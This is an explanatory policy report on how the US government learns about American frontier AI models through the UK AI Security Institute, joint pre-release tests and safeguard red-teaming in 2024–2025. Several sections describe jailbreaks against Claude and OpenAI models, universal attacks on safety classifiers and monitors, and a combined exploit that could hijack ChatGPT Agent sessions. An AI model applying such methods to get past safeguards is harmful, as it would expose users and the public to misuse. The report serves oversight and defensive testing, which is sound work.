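# American reliance on the UK AI Security Institute and allied testers for knowledge of US frontier models

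## How governments get to see an American company's unreleased models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come mostly from a few American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials want to know what these models can do before the public gets them, because a model could help users break into computer networks or design a pathogen as soon as it is released. The United States and the United Kingdom both set up testing bodies in 2023, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), respectively. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The US government therefore has a reason to rely on AISI for knowledge about American models. How far it can do so depends on how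 much of a model outsiders get to see, when they see it, and who sets the terms.

### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, a developer decides how much computing power to use, on what data and in which data centres. It then starts a training run, the period of computation in which it makes a model or trains an existing one further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that the most capable systems took months to train and that only a few companies could manage such a run, once or twice a year. At the planning stage, an outsider can learn how large the run will be, where it will take place and how well the company guards it, but nobody can test the result yet. Belfield explains that governments used computing power as a proxy for danger because developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained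 it, or even after they have put it on the market. Officials can ask about computing power in advance, and a high threshold exempts all but the largest companies. Belfield concedes that the proxy works less well if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

During the training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in its training. An outsider who can test several of them can see roughly when an ability or a bad habit appeared, and can look for the change in training that came before it. The run ends with a finished model, though developers often train it further between releases. They also add safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) to stop misuse. A tester who receives the model at this stage can measure its behaviour, but can seldom tell from that alone what the developer did to produce it.

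A company's own staff sometimes start using a model well before any customer does, and some models are never released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders, and they want auditors to examine internal use as well as products. In pre-release testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it generally available. If that body gets the model only shortly before release, the company's engineers may already have worked with it for some time.

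Anyone can test a model after its release and learn something about it. In April 2024 AISI tested several publicly available models. It wrote in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards. The finding was useful, but any user of those models could have exploited the weakness before the institute described it.

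### What Washington could demand until January 2025

For almost fifteen months, the US government had a legal claim to information about the earliest of these stages. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring information from any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The section relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets a president require reports from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence.

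Such a company had to describe its ongoing and planned training and the physical and digital security around it. It had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how it protected them. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's output, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

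The threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations over a model's training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the general model threshold. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Biden's reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models and covered few or none of those already in use.

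The reporting duty required companies to supply "information, reports, or records". The test results among them came from the companies' own testing, and the duty did not require developers to let officials run the models.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under the proposal, a company would notify the Bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. The Bureau would then send questions about training, weights, security and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more to clarify its answers if asked. After reporting once, a company would have to report for seven further quarters even if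 it had nothing new to declare. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The Bureau's proposal defined a training run broadly, as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included the later fine-tuning that shapes a model's behaviour. But it applied the threshold to each run, whereas Biden had applied it to the model as a whole, so a smaller round of further training on an existing model might have gone unreported. The companies' answers would also have stayed secret, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing or disclosing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

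The rule was still only a proposal in mid-November 2024, the date of the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Biden's order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) and told two White House directors to review whatever agencies had done under it. This cancelled the instruction to Commerce and, with it, the only general federal duty to tell the government about a large training run before it began. Belfield had written four months earlier that, until recently, governments had heard of new models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice, and the US government was now in that position again.

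Trump's later policy did not restore the duty. His executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review before release. It gives special attention to "covered frontier models", which the government classes as having advanced cyber capabilities. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report from July 2026, still listed mandatory testing as something Congress might consider.

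### Two testing bodies that have to ask

AISI is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It also had an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

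The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to American models dates from the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By February 2024 the institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. This testing had no statutory basis, and AISI cannot compel a developer to give it a model. In May 2024 the institute noted that Britain had introduced no new legislation on AI and described the companies' part in testing as "real engagement". Most of the developers that matter to AISI are headquartered outside Britain.

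CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Biden's order and outlasted it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new list of tasks. MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* that these included "voluntary agreements" with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, throughout.

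CAISI cannot compel access either. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which NIST was to receive major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but which did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the power to halt a model's use does not include a right to inspect it, let alone to inspect the next one during training. The Associated Press compares the situation with car safety, where US government staff run crash tests themselves and then publish the data.

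### What "access" can mean

When a company announces that a government has had access to a model, it may mean any of several kinds of access. The most limited is the public interface, through which the tester uses the model as a customer would. Refusals are hard to interpret at this level. If the model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards prevented an answer. To measure what the model can do, testers need a reduced-safeguard model, a version in which the developer has weakened or removed the safeguards.

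When testing whether the safeguards hold against a determined attacker, it helps to know what the filters look for, which layer of the system blocked a request, and what the company monitors. Testers without these details have to find weak points by trial and error, and if they find none in the days allotted, they haven't learnt much.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide all or part of it from customers. Testers who can read it have some evidence, though not proof, of why a model acted as it did. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, made a related point to the Associated Press about models that carry out tasks on their own. If a tester checks only that an agent booked a flight, the agent passes, and a serious mistake along the way goes unnoticed unless someone looks at every step.

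A tester learns little about training from any of this. That requires checkpoints, or the developer's records of what data it used, what behaviour it rewarded, how much computing each phase took and what went wrong. Brundage and colleagues ask for access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to how much confidence an audit is meant to give. They divide that confidence into four levels. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly the properties of one system. At the highest, they can rule out that the company has deceived them on anything important. Brundage and colleagues judge that current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and that the top two are not yet feasible.

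The terms of access matter as much as its depth. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or would like to, so they have an interest in wider access. Their description still fits AISI and CAISI, which cannot insist on better terms.

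### How British findings can reach Washington

The US government is most likely to learn of a worrying finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) about an American model if American officials took part in the testing. In a memorandum of April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations from the end of that year. In a joint test, American staff can see the evidence themselves and question the method, provided the developer gives both teams the same access.

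British officials can also pass findings to American ones in confidence. The two governments have many channels for this, and a warning could arrive within hours, long before a model's release. Outsiders know least about this route. AISI's contracts with developers are mostly secret, so the public usually cannot tell whether it may give a company's information to another government.

The International Network is a wider group of ten government testing bodies, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025. Its members run joint exercises and compare methods. Better methods may help CAISI with its own tests, but they can't replace a finding about a particular unreleased model.

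The remaining source is published material. AISI publishes its own reports, and developers often describe outside tests in the documents that accompany a new model. Because anyone in Washington or Beijing can read these, they may omit the details that a security official would most want. They often come out with the model or after it, when there is less time to act. When a developer reports on the tests, it chooses which of the testers' findings to mention.

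A finding may travel by more than one of these routes, and the confidential one leaves few public traces. Silence in the public record is therefore weak evidence in either direction: it does not show that London told Washington nothing, and it gives no grounds for assuming that London told it everything. Seven cases between 2024 and late 2026 allow a closer look, and the same questions apply to each:

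1. Which bodies had access to the model, and was an American one among them?
2. What kind of access did they have, and at what stage of the model's life?
3. What did they find?
4. Which of those findings are known to have reached the US government, and by what route?
5. Did anyone outside the company learn something about how it trained the model, or only about the model it had finished?

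## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Donelan described it to Parliament two weeks later in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). AISI and CAISI intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, and to do technical research together. They planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. They would also share information across their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

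The mention of contracts matters because a developer's contract with AISI could presumably forbid AISI to pass on its findings, and the memorandum would not override that. The memorandum also doesn't appear to bind the two governments. Donelan described what they "intend" to do, and neither her statement nor the press release, the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), claims legal force for the document. Governments commonly use such memoranda for promises that no court will enforce. The planned joint test of a public model was also modest, and the published terms did not promise the Americans access to an unreleased one.

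In June 2024 Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to its model card, quoted by Stein-Perlman (2024) in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with CAISI. CAISI had not yet announced any access agreement with Anthropic, so the US government seems to have learned about this model from AISI before it could test such models itself. The quoted passage includes none of the results. Stein-Perlman suspected that AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. He warned that a tester with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later find. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for his suspicion, but the warning applies to any short test.

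### The American institute gets its own access

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced CAISI's memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under these agreements, CAISI would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring abilities and risks and reducing those risks, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. CAISI renegotiated the agreements in May 2026.

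The announcement gave AISI a supporting role. CAISI planned to work with it on feedback to both companies about possible safety improvements, MeriTalk reported. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes a statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the American agreement without mentioning AISI. He said it was important that pre-release testing happen "at the national level" and that the US needed to keep its lead.

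### What the testers had, and for how long

The two institutes then ran pre-release tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. They gave each developer their initial findings before the model came out. Four weeks after Sonnet's release, the institutes published their report on it under the names they then used (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentions the government tests but leaves out the results. The institutes published these 13 days later in a second joint report, also US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

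The number of days the testers had is not public, and both reports mention only a "limited period" of access. If CAISI received the upgraded Sonnet only after signing its agreement with Anthropic, it had less than eight weeks. In that time, staff at both institutes had to try their tests on practice tasks, fix any problems, run the full set and review the results. They warned that users with more time would probably get more out of the models and find better ways past the safeguards.

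US AISI and UK AISI received an early version of o1 that had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they thought that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release.

The testers compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the June version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. For the o1 tests, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. The table below gives the best comparison model's score in brackets. In the cyber tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

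| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
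| General reasoning | AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These scores are out of date. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page in the research group's catalogue of models, ranks o1 first of 86 models at its release and 117th of 240 since.

The results were also noisy. The institutes reported two sets of scores for the upgraded Sonnet within about a month, because it served as a comparison model for o1. Its score on CAISI's machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%, while its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% to 46%. In the meantime, CAISI had doubled the number of attempts at each machine-learning task, and AISI's count of apprentice tasks had gone from 14 to 13. Most of the gaps between models in the table are no larger than these changes. The entry "36% or 46%" reflects an inconsistency in the o1 report, which gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation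 of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%. The two figures differ by little more than one task.

### Hacking

CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Each attempt ended when the model found the string or had sent 100 messages. Sonnet's results differed from those of the best comparison model by less than the measurement error. o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, and three more in cryptography. No model in either round solved a challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it longer than 75 minutes, and the hardest challenge had taken almost 25 hours.

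Of AISI's 47 challenges, 15 came from a public competition, and experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill it required. The levels ranged from a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little about security, through an apprentice with one to three years' experience, to a well-resourced state. The upgraded Sonnet failed all three tasks above apprentice level, as did the models tested alongside it. In the December round, Sonnet solved one task above that level, which o1 failed.

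AISI also had people help Sonnet with tasks it had failed alone, since a real attacker would work alongside the model. On one hard task, Sonnet reliably found two of the three flaws it needed but could not exploit the third, a weakness in the cryptography, even with hints. On another, which required sending victims to a false internet address, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Unlike a success rate alone, these tests can show officials how much skill a human attacker would still need to supply.

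Both institutes called their hacking tests narrow. AISI had no challenges at the level of a state's hackers and only a few above apprentice level. It did not test whether the models could automate social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access. AISI wrote that it could not assess the limit of o1's abilities in the time available, so an intelligence official could not have learned from these results the most that o1 could do for a skilled attacker.

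### Biology

The only public biology results are the American ones. CAISI used five of the eight sections of LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Those five sections contain 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory procedures, and reading figures and tables in papers. LAB-Bench also provides scores from PhD-level biologists, which CAISI could compare with the models' scores.

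The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, procedures and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than them on sequences when CAISI let it write and run code with standard biology packages. With the same tools, o1 came close to the experts on sequences but did not match them. It matched them on cloning when CAISI took its most frequent answer over 20 trials.

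For the o1 test, CAISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores on most of these fell, which suggests that models had benefited from ruling out wrong options. Some of the errors were tiny, such as an answer of 380 where the correct length was 379.

These tests did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. CAISI tested ordinary research skills and, in the Sonnet report, expressly excluded knowledge of biological weapons. After the o1 test, CAISI was still uncertain how the scores related to real-world risk and suggested trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help. AISI also tested biology, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that those findings were not being published, and NIST said the same for o1.

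### Software and AI development

The institutes tested how much the models could help build other AI systems. CAISI chose nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public set in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model or make it faster. One task is to produce a program that recognises sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best known human result. The upgraded Sonnet's lead over its June predecessor was not statistically significant, and o1 was level with the best comparison models.

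AISI's tasks would take an expert between a few minutes and several hours. It had adapted more than half of its types of task from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own. Both models did respectably on short tasks, but on the longer machine-learning tasks Sonnet succeeded only 5% of the time and o1 2%. AISI admitted that in the Sonnet round it might have counted some technical faults as failures of the model. Difficulty using tools may also have lowered o1's scores. On a set of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

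### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. Some months earlier, AISI had used a publicly known method to write a jailbreak prompt for the June version, and it tried the same prompt on the upgraded model. According to US AISI and UK AISI, Sonnet complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, at the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. AISI also tested Sonnet as an agent that could use tools, and a simple template raised the share of harmful tasks the model would take on from 12.9% to 84.4%. AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker.

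CAISI tried four attacks and scored the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1, but with any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5. CAISI used an automated grader that it had adjusted against 50 answers scored by its staff. The grader matched the staff's score exactly on 32 of these and came within one point on 47, so individual scores were rough, but the overall effect was far too large to be a grading error.

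The grader was a version of the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had built to be helpful without refusing and had not made public. CAISI used it because an ordinary model might refuse to read the harmful material. CAISI therefore had at least some use of a model with reduced safeguards. The report describes this version only as a grader and does not mention using it to measure what Sonnet could do in hacking or biology.

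### What Washington got from London

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel. That is a fair description of both the Sonnet and o1 exercises. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on method and on interpreting the results. CAISI had its own access to the models and would have known most of what it reported about them without AISI.

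CAISI got some things from AISI that it would have struggled to replace. LAB-Bench, Cybench and MLAgentBench were all public, so a model could have met the questions or their answers in its training data. Most of AISI's hacking challenges were private, which made their results harder to attribute to such exposure, and the joint reports gave CAISI those results. It is not public whether CAISI also received the challenges and could have run them itself. CAISI ran both its Cybench and its machine-learning tests with Inspect, testing software that AISI had developed and released openly.

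Two of CAISI's four attacks on Sonnet also came from AISI. One was the private prompt from the June version, and the other was a public attack that AISI had modified. CAISI could not have used the private prompt without AISI's help, but its conclusion did not depend on that help, because the other two attacks also got past the safeguards. One of those was public, and CAISI had adapted the other from a public one. The reports identify no finding for which AISI had to rely on CAISI in the same way.

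The memorandum allowed the institutes to share unpublished results, subject to law and contract, so CAISI may have seen AISI's biology findings. US AISI and UK AISI do not state whether it did.

Experts from at least four other parts of the US government took part directly in the American tests of o1. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks, read transcripts of the models' attempts and commented on how realistic the Cybench challenges were and what the models' strengths might mean for real operations. NIST adds that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. It mentions no such help with Sonnet. There is no public account of whether any of these experts saw AISI's transcripts or private challenges, or of what they told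 their own agencies.

### What the tests revealed about training

The joint tests revealed very little about either model's training. For each model, the institutes describe one pre-release version and no series of checkpoints. They do not report how much computing the developers had used or what behaviour they had rewarded. If the Commerce Department knew more, it must have learned it another way, perhaps through the reports that Executive Order 14110 still required from companies with training runs above its computing threshold.

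AISI looked for one trace of Sonnet's training by comparing its scores on public and private hacking challenges. A model that had seen the public challenges during training should do worse on the private ones, and Sonnet did slightly worse. But AISI called the comparison highly uncertain because the tasks were few and of different kinds, and the people who graded their difficulty knew which were public.

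The June version of Sonnet had complied with 98.7% of requests at the first attempt when the old jailbreak was used. The October version complied less often on the same requests, but still did so most of the time. Whatever Anthropic had changed between the two versions had not removed the weakness, and the test could not show what the company had changed or whether it had tried to fix this problem.

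The institutes tested a version of o1 that OpenAI had not quite finished, which probably explains the faults they encountered. They worked around these faults and made no claims about other versions. Their results cannot show whether OpenAI later fixed the faults through further training, or how the public release of o1 would have scored.

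## The joint testing of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted the Biden administration, and both companies kept giving the American and British institutes access to their systems after January 2025. The institutes had mostly measured what nearly finished models could do in 2024, but in 2025 they spent months trying to break the companies' safeguards, and the companies repaired weaknesses as the testing continued.

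Both companies described this work on 12 September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The governments published much less. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Almost everything the public knows about these tests therefore comes from the companies being tested, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

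NIST described CAISI's task in the terms of Trump's AI Action Plan, under which the centre was to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks such as malicious hackers. But NIST also wrote that CAISI had been helping developers in this way for the past year, a period that began under Biden.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks for a user by browsing websites, running code and using other software. A security flaw in such a product can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot, because users may have logged it in to their accounts. CAISI had already tested OpenAI's models for more than a year for their capabilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. In July it began testing the agent's security, and OpenAI called this testing a preliminary step into a new kind of work.

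CAISI used its pre-release access to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made the two software flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, its team, which included specialists in both conventional computer security and AI, got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model. Their proof of concept worked about half the time. A team with less time, or with only one of these specialties, might have reported the flaws as harmless.

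CAISI told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix seems to have come after customers had started using the product. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

### AISI and the safeguards against biological misuse

AISI worked on a different danger, biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent "High" in this category under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. The rating is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but applied the rating as a precaution because its earlier models had come close and this one was slightly better. The rating required the company to add stronger safeguards.

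AISI began attacking those safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. They would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and they would attack it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions to follow up on AISI's findings.

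AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes to its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Some of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had put the product together, which let harmful material enter or leave without passing through moderation. AISI would have missed these if it had tested only the model instead of the whole product.

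According to OpenAI, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and banned the account. Neither OpenAI nor AISI gave success rates when describing the work in September, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. The number of faults reported is little help either, because a dozen minor ones may matter less than a single serious one.

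### Both institutes at Anthropic

At Anthropic, both institutes tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Each institute had its own agreement with the company. They received several early versions of the classifiers and tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic kept supplying newer versions afterwards. The arrangement began as consultations and grew over a year into continuing access, with daily contact during critical periods.

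The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses individually. A universal jailbreak revealed a more general problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically, and had recently used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account.

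The institutes also questioned Anthropic's reasoning and advised it on what evidence it needed to support its claims about risk, how it should monitor models in use, and how fast it could respond to a problem. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities the institutes found or which institute found each one.

### What the testers learned from continuing access

OpenAI let AISI switch off some layers of OpenAI's safeguards and test the others separately, so AISI could tell which one had stopped a request. The company also supplied models with reduced safeguards, as Anthropic did for both institutes. Those testing Anthropic's systems could develop an attack on a completely unprotected model and then adapt it to each additional defence.

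The companies also let the testers see how the safeguards reached their decisions. An ordinary user of Claude learns only whether a classifier has blocked a request. Anthropic gave the institutes the classifiers' scores, so they could see after each attempt whether they were getting closer to evading detection. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning its safety monitors produced before each decision, which could show why a monitor had missed something. The trade publication VentureBeat called AISI's access "unprecedented" and described it as access to the reasoning of ChatGPT Agent itself, but OpenAI's September account mentions only the monitors' reasoning.

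Both companies gave the testers their internal policies on forbidden content, so the testers knew what the safeguards were supposed to catch. Anthropic also gave them a list of known weaknesses and a description of how its safeguards fitted together, which guided their search. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise have shut the testers out after they triggered enough warnings.

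The testers also benefited from having more time. In 2024 the institutes could not tell whether Anthropic had tried to fix a known weakness in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 the testers reported a weakness, saw the company's response, and could then attack the repaired version using what they had learned about earlier versions.

A short test can mislead if the product has a fault that week. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT Agent's knowledge of biology for OpenAI. During the testing, the agent apparently stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began answering after one brief step of reasoning. OpenAI reported that the agent then did worse on some questions than o3, an older OpenAI model. A tester who saw the agent only that week might have concluded that it was less capable than o3.

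OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can examine safeguards more deeply than a single test before release, and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion. But generous access makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had information and tools no real attacker would have, so some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover. Testers also lose some independence, because after months of helping a company repair its safeguards they may be inclined to think well of the result, and neither institute published its own assessment alongside the companies' accounts.

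The testers learned more about safeguards than about how the companies had trained their main models. AISI could see how further training affected the performance of OpenAI's classifiers, and probably learned something about why OpenAI chose that remedy. Anthropic wrote that the institutes had access "at various stages of model development", but its examples all concerned safeguards. Neither company mentioned giving the institutes a series of checkpoints, or records of the data, computing power and rewards used in a training run.

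### What each government learned for itself

CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so the US government did not need British help to learn of them. OpenAI does not mention AISI in connection with that work. It is not public whether CAISI told AISI about the flaws before OpenAI described them in September.

The positions were reversed for OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI had the evidence, and OpenAI named no American government body as a participant. CAISI could have received the findings from AISI, since the memorandum of April 2024 provided for sharing information, or from OpenAI under CAISI's agreement with the company. Otherwise, it would have had to wait for the published account, which appeared more than a month after GPT-5 and contained few details. CAISI had tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's models, so American officials may have known how much help a model could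 give an attacker without knowing how easily an attacker could get that help.

NIST wrote that the improvements at both companies resulted from CAISI's evaluations, "which were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". "Partnership" could mean that the institutes exchanged all their results, or only that they coordinated their plans. NIST's statement also gives CAISI some of the credit for biological safeguards that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested. AISI wrote that its work was meant to give "governments" a better understanding of AI's risks, but did not say which governments or how it informed them.

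Both governments had direct access at Anthropic, and each could have learned about the safeguards without the other. Anthropic did not separate their findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much CAISI would have missed without AISI. Neither the companies nor the institutes explained in September why CAISI had tested the security of OpenAI's agent while AISI tested its biological safeguards.

### The technology agreement of September 2025

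Six days after the companies published their accounts, Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The agreement covered AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. One of its many plans for AI was to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI. According to the text, published as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the governments intended to do this by working towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improving their understanding of the most advanced models' abilities, and exchanging staff.

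The White House announcement *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The focus on measurement and standards was clear, but the item on the institutes did not promise to share test results, run joint tests or give one institute access to models that the other had received. The 2024 memorandum had been more specific about joint testing and information.

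The new agreement was not legally binding, committed neither side to spend money, and left existing agreements, including the 2024 memorandum, unaffected. Under the White House text, it would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement that the two governments had reached in May 2025.

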